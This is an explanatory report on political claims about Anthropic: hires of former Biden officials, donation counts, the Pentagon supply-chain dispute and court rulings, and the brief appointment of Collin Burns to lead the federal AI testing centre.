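Two days after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Sacks shared a 2024 clip of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describing the Biden administration's plans for AI. Sacks wrote "True" and added that Biden's AI staffers had gone to work for Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site that campaigns against what it sees as censorship by technology companies.

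The post is partly right. Kelly joined Anthropic within two months of leaving the government, and Chhabra within about six months of the end of Biden's term. But Sacks wrote as though Biden's AI staff had moved there as a group. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of Biden's approach, looked into where 35 former Biden staffers who had some role in AI policy had gone. It found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. Even if Kelly, Chhabra, Buchanan and Merkel were all among the 35, they would be only about a ninth of the group.

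Sacks also did not name any staffers or say whether those who joined Anthropic had met Andreessen. MRC Free Speech America went further and wrote that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the agenda Andreessen described, but it offered no evidence that Kelly, Chhabra or Buchanan had said any of what he reported.

On 27 March Sacks changed his emphasis again, saying on his podcast that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips abroad. He conceded that its reasons might be ideological, but said the rules would still lead to regulatory capture because they would protect big companies from new competitors. MRC Free Speech America quotes him as calling this a "philosophical objection". This argument is more careful than the one he made in October, and it doesn't depend on anyone's previous employer.

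### What Andreessen said happened

Andreessen runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. He has described his 2024 meetings with Biden officials at least three times, and his account has become more specific.

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz explained on their podcast why they were endorsing Trump. Andreessen said officials had told them that the government once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He also warned that the 2023 executive order would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of large companies. But according to Fortune (2024), he asked whether officials were ignorant or were building a cartel deliberately.

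In November, Marc Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the spring meetings were the most alarming he had ever attended. In the clip, included in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he said officials had laid out a plan for a few large companies under complete government control. In December, in the interview that Sacks endorsed, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had promised to wrap two or three companies in a "government cocoon" and protect them from competition. Start-ups, he said, were "not going to be allowed to exist".

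If officials told Andreessen in the spring that they wanted a protected group of companies, it is odd that he was still wondering in July whether they meant to create one. However, he may not have said all he knew in July, and a news report of a 90-minute podcast leaves a lot out.

Andreessen also has interests at stake. He invests in start-ups, which the plan he described would have ruined, and he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. The Free Press, which published the Weiss interview, disclosed that he and his wife were among its early investors. In July he had called a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, not AI policy, his "final straw". These facts are reasons to look for corroboration, just as Moskovitz's donations are, but they don't show that Andreessen made the story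 up. Sacks isn't an independent witness either, since he went on Andreessen Horowitz's own show in November 2025 to discuss what a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) calls a "regulatory capture playbook".

The Biden administration's public position was the opposite of the plan Andreessen described. In January 2024 it held a listening session on competition in AI, and the White House (2024) said afterwards that it was committed to promoting competition, including through antitrust law. The National Economic Council and the National Security Council, where Kelly and Chhabra worked, both sent representatives. Officials can say something different in private.

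Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the account when Weiss asked him about it. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said OpenAI and other companies had met the administration, but nobody had proposed such an arrangement. Altman would have had reason to deny a plan that favoured his company, but he had no wish to defend Biden's officials, who he said weren't competent enough to carry one out. His denial makes a settled plan less likely. An official could still have made the remarks, because Altman was describing OpenAI's meetings, not Andreessen's.

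The executive order fits Andreessen's account badly. It made developers of the largest models report to the government, but it did not require a licence or limit the number of companies. If officials did plan to favour two or three companies, OpenAI and Google would have been obvious candidates, and only the later hires connect the story to Anthropic in particular.

### The records on Buchanan

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published the records of Buchanan's time at the White House on loan from CSET, where he had directed a project on cybersecurity and AI. The newspaper linked Buchanan to Anthropic through Moskovitz, who funded CSET via Open Philanthropy and invested in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021. It said Buchanan then worked on policies that Anthropic supported.

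Records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary and benefits, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for his work in the White House. Open Philanthropy had supported his earlier work at CSET, which no doubt helped make him a candidate for the job. Critics may reasonably worry about the influence this gives a funder over who becomes an expert, but it is different from paying for a White House adviser.

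The case for Buchanan's influence is much stronger than the case for any Horizon fellow's. The Examiner cites Semafor's description of him as "one of the key architects" of the limits on chip exports to China. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* introduces him as part of a small White House team that moved early on export controls. So he shaped a policy that Anthropic wanted. After Trump took office, the company wrote to his administration urging it to keep the controls.

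It is harder to argue that he did so for Anthropic's sake. The government issued its first broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. Those controls also built on Republican policy, since Trump's first administration had restricted sales to the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC. The Examiner overstates the later change when it says that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", because in December 2025 his administration was still keeping Nvidia's most advanced chips from China.

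Buchanan told the newspaper that he had taken leave from his professorship to help the United States stay ahead of China in AI and to make the technology "safe, secure, and trustworthy". He said he had followed the ethics rules, and that Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring technical academics into government. The records show who paid him but not whether he discussed a role with Anthropic before he left the White House, which matters more in judging the 2025 hires.

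### Reward, expertise or conviction

Sacks implied in his post that Anthropic was rewarding officials for helping it. All three had worked on policies the company liked. Kelly's institute tested Anthropic's models, and the company had praised the institute's creation. But Kelly's agreement with OpenAI gave the same access to OpenAI's models, so by that reasoning OpenAI would have owed her the same reward. Buchanan, who had the most influence on AI policy across the White House, received an advisory role rather than a full-time job.

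Chhabra has also criticised the administration he served. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on Anthropic's behalf that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. He credited Trump's first administration with vital early controls, and he compared any loosening of the chip rules to the Clinton administration's decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization. A Republican chaired the subcommittee, so saying this had some advantage, but it still fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic hired him as thanks for Biden's policies.

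The dates of the job talks would be the best evidence of whether a job was a reward. Federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from taking part in particular matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job, and senior officials must notify their ethics office when such talks begin. A notice from early 2025 would make a reward look unlikely. If the notice dated from 2024, while the official was still dealing with Anthropic, it would be serious evidence of a reward, especially if the official had not recused themselves.

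Anthropic may instead have hired these officials for their knowledge and contacts. Few people understood chip controls as well as Chhabra or government testing of AI models as well as Kelly. Anthropic has also hired for similar reasons outside Biden's circle. In May 2026 it hired James Baker, who ran the Pentagon's long-range strategy office from 2015 to 2025 under presidents of both parties (Defense One, 2026).

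Contacts are a weaker explanation for the hires. A company that wanted good relations with Trump's White House in 2025 would hardly have chosen Biden's advisers, and The Information's report suggests that the choice did harm. Former Biden officials could still be useful with Democrats in Congress or with the next Democratic president. This applies most to Merkel, the former Senate liaison, and least to Kelly, because Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her job as making sure that AI benefits all humanity, which is not a lobbyist's job. Calendars and lobbying reports would show how much time each of them spent with former colleagues and what they discussed.

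The officials and the company may also simply have agreed. Anthropic was already asking the White House for tighter chip controls and government oversight of tests for national security risks in March 2025, before Chhabra appeared as its spokesman, according to *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025). Chhabra and Buchanan had both been at CSET, where such ideas were common. A Semafor columnist who had covered the October quarrel judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides disagreed about the nature of the technology. Sacks came close to accepting this in March 2026.

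Anthropic's convictions and its commercial interests both favor chip controls, since controls that slow Chinese AI companies also hold back Anthropic's competitors. This makes it hard to tell which motive is behind its position. A decision that loses the company money is clearer evidence of conviction. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based, and Amodei says it gave up significant revenue by doing so, though he did not say how much. The most useful evidence about the officials themselves would be a public disagreement with Anthropic on a question where it stood to lose money, or proof that they had turned down better offers elsewhere.

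Based on what is known, expertise and shared conviction explain the hires better than the idea that the jobs were a reward. Expertise and conviction are hard to separate, because a company that believes in chip controls will want people who know how to write them. Anthropic could have hired the officials for either reason without working for the Democratic Party.

### Why OpenAI escaped the label

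OpenAI has also employed Biden officials, so it would count as a Democratic company too if such hires were the test. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, was acting under secretary of defense for policy under Biden. She joined OpenAI as a senior adviser, according to the Dickey Center's *Sasha Baker '05*. Katrina Mulligan, who has also led national security work there, was chief of staff to Biden's Army secretary and had worked at the Center for American Progress. According to Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*, she was also Barack Obama's first hire for his Senate campaign. Anna Makanju, listed as vice president of global affairs in Aspen Security Forum's *Anna Makanju*, advised Biden when he was vice president.

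OpenAI has kept hiring from both parties. In September 2026 it hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, to run policy in the Northeast. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had worked for the speaker of the Georgia House, would do the same job in the Southeast. These hires support Amodei's remark about the industry as a whole.

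The officials Anthropic hired differ from those OpenAI hired in a way that supports Sacks. Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan, who joined Anthropic, had written or carried out the AI policies that Trump's advisers wanted to undo, whereas Sasha Baker and Mulligan, who joined OpenAI, had worked mainly on defence. The phrase "Biden AI staffers" therefore describes Anthropic's recruits much better than OpenAI's. The timing of Anthropic's hires was also more conspicuous, because Kelly and Chhabra arrived during Trump's first months back in office.

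The chief executives also behaved very differently. Fortune's *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump* (2025) reported that Altman said in January 2025 he had changed his mind about Trump. He later accompanied the president to the Middle East. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that OpenAI was represented at a White House dinner for technology leaders in September 2025 and that Amodei was absent. His absence proves little by itself, since Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not attend either. But Amodei had also insulted Trump, and Anthropic opposed the White House on state regulation and was the only major AI lab to back SB 53.

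OpenAI did not receive the same treatment as Anthropic, even when the two companies shared a policy. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic in 2026, OpenAI announced its own deal and said it contained the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had asked for, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). Anthropic's hires did matter, because they had irritated Trump's officials from the start. But OpenAI's experience suggests that a company could employ prominent Democrats without being called a Democratic company if it stayed on good terms with the president.

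## The 2026 break with Anthropic and the count of its Democrats

On 27 February 2026 President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Reporters then examined the careers and political donations of people connected with the company and found many Democrats. Most of their findings are accurate. But the dispute between the government and Anthropic, under way since the previous autumn, was over what the military could do with Claude.

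### A quarrel over contract terms

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. By August 2025 it also had a $200 million Pentagon contract, as did Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

Anthropic later described the contract talks in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This is Anthropic's account, but Axios' *Anthropic vs. White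 House puts $60 billion at risk* also says the dispute centred on those two uses. Axios had first reported the dispute several weeks before the break.

Amodei published his reasons on 26 February, arguing that AI was not yet good enough to run weapons by itself and that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, replied that the military must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. Hegseth had a serious point, because commanders can't easily plan around a tool whose maker forbids some tasks, and voters can't remove the maker. Neither man's argument depends on which party is in power.

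The talks failed the next day. After Trump's post, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of its systems. He wrote that the terms of service of Anthropic's "defective altruism" would never outweigh the safety of American troops. The pun mocked effective altruism, a movement associated with AI safety, whereas Trump's post attacked the political left. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Axios pointed out that, taken literally, this would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic.

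Fox News's inventory of Anthropic's Democrats, published in March, and the conservative site Breitbart's count of political donations both came after the break, so they can't have caused the dispute. Partisan dislike might have contributed, because Anthropic's hiring of Biden officials had irritated the White House by mid-2025, before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses".

### What the courts have decided

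Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. The results so far conflict.

The first law, Section 3252 of the military code, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, a Biden nominee in California, ruled that this did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. She said officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*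 reports that Lin issued a permanent injunction.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, regardless of its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also rejected the company's free-speech claim.

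Trump nominated both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. Another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. ABC News reported that, in her view, a supplier that is open about enforcing its own limits is not the kind of danger the law covers.

The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank allied with Trump took the Pentagon's side and cited the company's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek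 (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

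Neither ruling depends on who works for Anthropic or who funds it. Lin's comes closest to the partisan question, because she found that the government's stated reason was a pretext. But she found that the motive was anger at public criticism, which a company run by Republicans could also have provoked.

### Fox News's inventory

Fox News presented its article as a look at the company's "Democratic and left-leaning connections", but it also listed Republicans. These are the people it named who had worked in party politics or an administration, along with one large donor.

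| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Sarah Heck (Obama's National Security Council); Brian Peters (Representative Jay Inslee); Maxwell Young (Senator Chuck Schumer); Maya Humes (2020 Biden campaign, then the Biden administration) | Jared Powell (two House Republicans); Mary Croghan (first Trump administration); Leah Graham (George W. Bush's administration and the Republican National Committee) |
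| Board of directors | Reed Hastings (donor) | Chris Liddell (first Trump administration) |
| National security advisory council | None named | Former senator Roy Blunt; Josh Hodges (adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson) |

Of the employees Fox listed, four had worked for Democrats and three for Republicans. Fox left out three Biden officials who had joined in 2025: Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Benjamin Merkel. Including them makes the count seven to three. The Democrats also held more of the senior posts. Heck ran public policy, Peters ran government affairs in North America, and Young ran policy communications. Fox did not describe any of the three Republican employees as the head of a team.

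The Republicans on the board and the advisory council reduce the imbalance, but advisers don't run the company. Fox named only two members of the council, which had eleven when Anthropic announced it. Fox also gave no figure for the whole policy staff, so readers can't tell from its article what share came from either party.

Some of the article's evidence is thin. It listed Chris Nulty, the head of external communications, partly because Airbnb's political committee had withheld money from lawmakers who voted to challenge the 2020 election results. Nulty worked for Airbnb at the time, but the article does not say that he made the decision. His reposts of calls to remove Trump from social media were better evidence. The article also cited, as evidence against Amodei, that the liberal writer Matt Yglesias had read drafts of one of his essays.

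Heck's public record on Trump is mixed. In 2020 she shared an article with the hashtag "#DumpTrump". Her promotion angered conservatives such as Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's adviser Stephen Miller. But she had more recently voiced public support for Trump's pledge to stop AI companies from passing their electricity costs on to households.

### What Amodei has said about Trump

Amodei's politics are easier to establish than his staff's. In 2018 he wrote on Facebook that Trump was a "serious and legitimate threat to the rule of law", according to a report by The Information that Fox cites. He later deleted the post. Before the 2024 election he compared Trump to a feudal warlord, and he reportedly endorsed Kamala Harris. Fox also says he has donated extensively to Democrats but doesn't give an amount.

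In March 2026 The Information published a leaked memo in which Amodei suggested that the administration was retaliating because Anthropic had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". He apologised and said the company had not leaked the memo. The memo can't have caused the February break, but it is good evidence of how he saw the president. His explanation also suited him, since it blamed the company's trouble on a lack of flattery rather than on its contract terms. Judge Lin's finding partly supports him, because she too thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its attitude.

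### How the count reached 99.8 percent

Breitbart reported that 99.8 percent of more than $200 million in political donations had gone to Democrats. Anthropic employees gave only $998,000 of that money, about half of one percent, and 82 percent of their gifts went to Democrats. Readers could easily mistake the 99.8 percent figure for the employees' own share.

Most of the total came from two men who don't work at Anthropic. Moskovitz, an early investor, gave $110 million, and Hastings, a board member, gave $20 million. Employees' gifts bring the sum to about $131 million, so at least $69 million came from other people in the count.

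The share depends on who is included. The calculations below assume that the total was exactly $200 million, that $400,000 of it did not go to Democrats, and that Moskovitz and Hastings gave only to Democrats.

| People counted | Total | Share to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Breitbart's count | $200 million | 99.8% |
| Everyone except Moskovitz | $90 million | about 99.6% |
| Everyone except Moskovitz and Hastings | $70 million | about 99.4% |
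| Employees only | $998,000 | 82% |
| Everyone, plus an imaginary investor who gave $197 million to Republicans | $397 million | about 50% |

The headline depends on adding investors and directors to the employees. It doesn't depend on Moskovitz and Hastings alone, since leaving them out hardly changes the result. Employees gave about $180,000 to recipients other than Democrats, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the $200 million total. Even if every employee had given only to Republicans, the Democratic share would still have been above 99 percent.

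The last row of the table uses the giving of Timothy Mellon, a banking heir who gave $197 million in the 2024 election, according to the OpenSecrets ranking in Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025). If someone like him had bought shares in Anthropic, the count would have gone from almost wholly Democratic to evenly divided, with no change in the company's staff, leaders or policies. Anthropic had more than 200 venture capital investors by early 2026, so a count of its backers' politics can change whenever it raises money.

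The same method would make other AI companies look Republican. Musk, who controls xAI, gave $291.5 million in the 2024 election, over $90 million more than the $200 million total for everyone in Breitbart's count. Marc Andreessen, whose account of Biden's AI plans David Sacks endorsed, ranked tenth on the OpenSecrets list with $42.4 million. Their gifts are good evidence of what the two men want from elections, but not of how engineers at xAI or at a start-up in Andreessen's portfolio vote.

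The employees' 82 percent is a better measure of the company itself. It still measures money rather than people, so a few large donors could account for much of it. Knowing whether it is unusual would require the same figure for OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Checking Moskovitz's gifts

Reports differ on how much Moskovitz gave to help Harris. Fox said he reportedly gave $38 million to FF PAC, a super PAC that supported her and is usually known as Future Forward. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums for political advertising but must name its donors. FF PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024), filed with the Federal Election Commission, puts his total for the year at $50 million. The report covers the last weeks of the campaign and lists $10 million from him on 18 October and $2 million on 22 October. Without those two gifts the total is $38 million, so Fox's figure was probably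 correct in mid-October but out of date by the election. OpenSecrets gives $50.7 million for all his federal gifts in that election, which fits the filing.

Even the $50 million may be too low. Of the $532 million that FF PAC received in 2024, about $256 million came from its own nonprofit arm, Future Forward USA Action, which doesn't disclose its donors. Sludge (2026) found that $173 million of the nonprofit's money came from three other nonprofits that don't disclose theirs either. Those records don't show that Moskovitz gave through these nonprofits, but they do mean that the public total for any donor is a minimum.

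Moskovitz also gave $35 million to Hillary Clinton and her allies in 2016, according to The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats*. In 2020 he gave almost $46 million to Future Forward, which was then backing Biden. InfluenceWatch lists the 2020 gifts at $91.78 million, about twice as much, possibly because it counted each one twice.

| Election | Moskovitz's gifts | Main beneficiary |
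|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $35 million | Hillary Clinton and allied groups |
| 2020 | Almost $46 million | Future Forward, for Biden |
| 2024 | $50.7 million | Future Forward, for Harris |

These add up to about $132 million. Breitbart's figure of $110 million therefore doesn't overstate Moskovitz's lifetime giving, although it is more than twice what he gave in the 2024 election. He gave about $81 million of the total before Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, so his support for the Democrats can't have begun as a way to protect the company. He could have had that motive for the later gifts, because by 2024 he had a financial interest in AI policy.

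The Washington Examiner reported that the Anthropic shares Moskovitz moved to his charity in 2025 had grown to about $500 million, and that he wanted to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. American charities may not give money to candidates or to groups that campaign for them, so the charity can't pass the profits to a super PAC, but it can spend them on AI safety research and policy fellows. The transfer therefore weakens the suspicion that Anthropic's success will pay for Democratic campaigns, but it doesn't address critics' concerns about Moskovitz's influence on AI policy.

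### From the company's politics to its policy

After these corrections, the claim that Anthropic's leadership leans Democratic still holds. Its chief executive opposed Trump and backed Harris, and more of its known policy staff had worked for Democrats than for Republicans. One of its best-known early investors is among the largest Democratic donors. Amodei's October 2025 statement that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics" doesn't change this.

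The two restrictions that the Pentagon objected to, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons, are much harder to explain by Anthropic's ties to Democrats. Both would bind a Democratic president as much as a Republican one. OpenAI, which had better relations with Trump, said that its own Pentagon deal contained the same limits. No one has produced evidence that Moskovitz or Hastings had a say in the contract terms.

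Anthropic's conduct before the break also fits badly with the idea that it was working for the Democrats. It let Trump's Pentagon use Claude from March 2025, and the military used the model in its operations in Venezuela and Iran. Hodges, the former adviser to Speaker Johnson, told Fox that Anthropic was "putting America first" and that it would be a mistake to cut it off "over vibes". He sits on the company's advisory council, so he has an interest in defending it, but he had little to gain among Republicans by doing so.

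A critic could still argue that Anthropic's politics affected how far it trusted the government. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" has to rely on officials to interpret the law reasonably, and executives who regard a president as a threat to the rule of law will be slower to agree. They might have accepted the same terms from a Harris administration. The Pentagon began using Claude only after Biden left office, and no Democratic administration ever made the demand, so there is no comparable case to check. Minutes of the negotiations, or an offer of looser terms to another government, would be better evidence than the staff's previous jobs.

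Relations with the White House have also changed while Anthropic's leaders stayed the same. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the White House led a thaw after the Pentagon dispute. The thaw ended in June 2026, when the head of Amazon warned the Treasury secretary that people could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. The government imposed export controls, and the company took the models offline. A person familiar with the administration's thinking complained that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". Relations worsened further because the company had brought in a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Officials were thus judging an outside expert by party in a dispute about software security. Amodei held the same opinions during the thaw as he had in February, so his politics can't by themselves explain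 these changes in relations.

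## The removal of Collin Burns from the federal AI testing centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, the government's centre for testing advanced AI models. He lost the post within days, and the Washington Post's sources said this was because of his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court. Senators and reporters had spent years tracing who paid AI policy staff, but their efforts had mostly led to letters and articles, not removals from office.

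### Two accounts of his exit

The Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He had been in the job for four days, according to Nimitz Tech's news roundup, *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026).

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April that Commerce had picked Burns, then switched to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, before it had finished onboarding Burns.

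| Question | Washington Post | Daily Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started? | Yes, he served four days | He was still in "the onboarding process" |
| Who ended it? | The White House | The Commerce Department |
| How? | He was asked to resign | The department selected someone else |
| Why? | His ties to Anthropic | No reason given |

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. New federal employees often spend their first days on forms and briefings, so Burns could still have been in onboarding four days into the job. According to a note under Mitchell's article, an earlier version had Burns leaving CAISI, which implies that he was already there. Mitchell also pointed out that the hire would have been significant because Anthropic was at odds with the administration, which is consistent with the Post's explanation. The main disagreement is over who made the decision, but both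 accounts could be partly right if the White House objected and Commerce then found a replacement.

The Commerce Department commented on the record only about Fall. A spokesman told the Daily Signal that Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead the world in evaluating the most capable models. A Commerce official, whom Mitchell did not name, thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department's statement neither confirms nor denies that Anthropic was the reason for Burns's removal.

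Most later coverage follows the Post. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the four days and the Anthropic ties as fact, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the director was "hired and then fired within days". Neither cites a source for this, so both may be repeating the Post. The Daily Signal kept to its own version when Mitchell returned to the subject in July.

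The Post's account is the more likely of the two, mainly because it explains why a department would drop its own choice so quickly, but it relies on anonymous sources. Burns's personnel file would show whether he had formally started the job, though probably not who wanted him removed.

### What the centre does

CAISI's staff test AI models, often before release, to find out what harm people could do with them. Johnson explains in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that they look at whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. They also study how adversaries might corrupt training data, according to Quartz (2026).

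Developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, when Elizabeth Kelly led the institute, and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI then removed the details of those three agreements from its website and, as Quartz noted, gave no public explanation.

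When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre its present purpose in June 2025, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Ted Cruz had made much the same complaint to RAND. The centre nevertheless kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, and Johnson reported in July 2026 that the White House was relying on it to judge which new models were much better at hacking than earlier ones.

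This work is hard to do from the outside. Testers who don't know how to get the best out of a model may conclude that it can't do something when it can. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are even harder to assess. Sayash Kapoor, who researches such tests, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who checks every step will find the mistake.

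Many people who have experience testing the largest models gained it at the companies that build them. Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, and the Biden administration had recruited Paul Christiano from the same pool. CAISI also has little money to compete with the companies for staff. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised CAISI's "informed experts" in a June letter (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*), but Nimitz Tech took Burns's removal as a sign of how hard it is to bring such people into government.

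### The conflict of interest

Burns had just worked at Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests, and this was a legitimate, nonpartisan reason to hesitate over him.

The problem would have become acute within two months, when Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. It lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Burns had been director, his staff would have been judging his former employer's work during a dispute between that company and his own department, and even an honest favourable result would have looked suspect.

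Federal ethics rules generally keep a new official out of specific matters involving an employer of the past year, unless the agency decides the official's help is worth the risk. A deputy could have handled Anthropic's models while Burns ran everything else. That would have been awkward in a centre that deals with five main developers, and impossible to keep up in a crisis like June's, but agencies manage such arrangements fairly often. Any Anthropic shares he held would have been a separate problem, which he could have solved by selling them. Reporters covering his removal did not say whether he had any.

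If the concern was conflict of interest, though, the time to raise it was before the appointment. Burns's job at Anthropic was on his LinkedIn profile, so Commerce presumably knew about it and chose him anyway. This suggests that the department and the White House disagreed about how much the job mattered, or that nobody at Commerce asked the White House.

### Leadership after Burns

Fall had a very different background. He ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He knew the agencies well but hadn't worked at an AI company. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that in June he was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick dealt with the dispute over Anthropic's models.

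Burns resigned on 20 July, after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. A department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but the April statement announced him as "the next Director" with no mention of a short stay. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in three weeks earlier as head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and kept that job.

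Commerce said in July that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, the Associated Press reported, and Raman was still doing both jobs. The centre had also stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with the president's preferred term for AI.

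Meanwhile the White House was taking more control of the centre. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were already reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could affect the centre's findings, while others hope the move will bring it more money.

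In the October report, a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April. If so, the White House gained a formal say in CAISI at about the time it reportedly forced Burns out as director. This fits the Post's account, though the invitation could have come before or after his removal, and the report doesn't link the two.

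### Party, effective altruism or Anthropic

No report on the removal says that anyone objected to Burns's party. There also appears to be no reporting on his political donations, party registration or campaign work, although his donations would be easy to check because federal filings list people who give a candidate more than $200.

The administration replaced Burns, a newcomer, with Fall, who had served in the president's first term. It may have wanted loyalty, or just someone it knew. Fall had also held posts at the Office of Naval Research from 2012 to 2014, under Barack Obama, according to ExecutiveGov. Those were research and management jobs, so they are little evidence of his politics, but serving in government under a Democrat did not rule him out.

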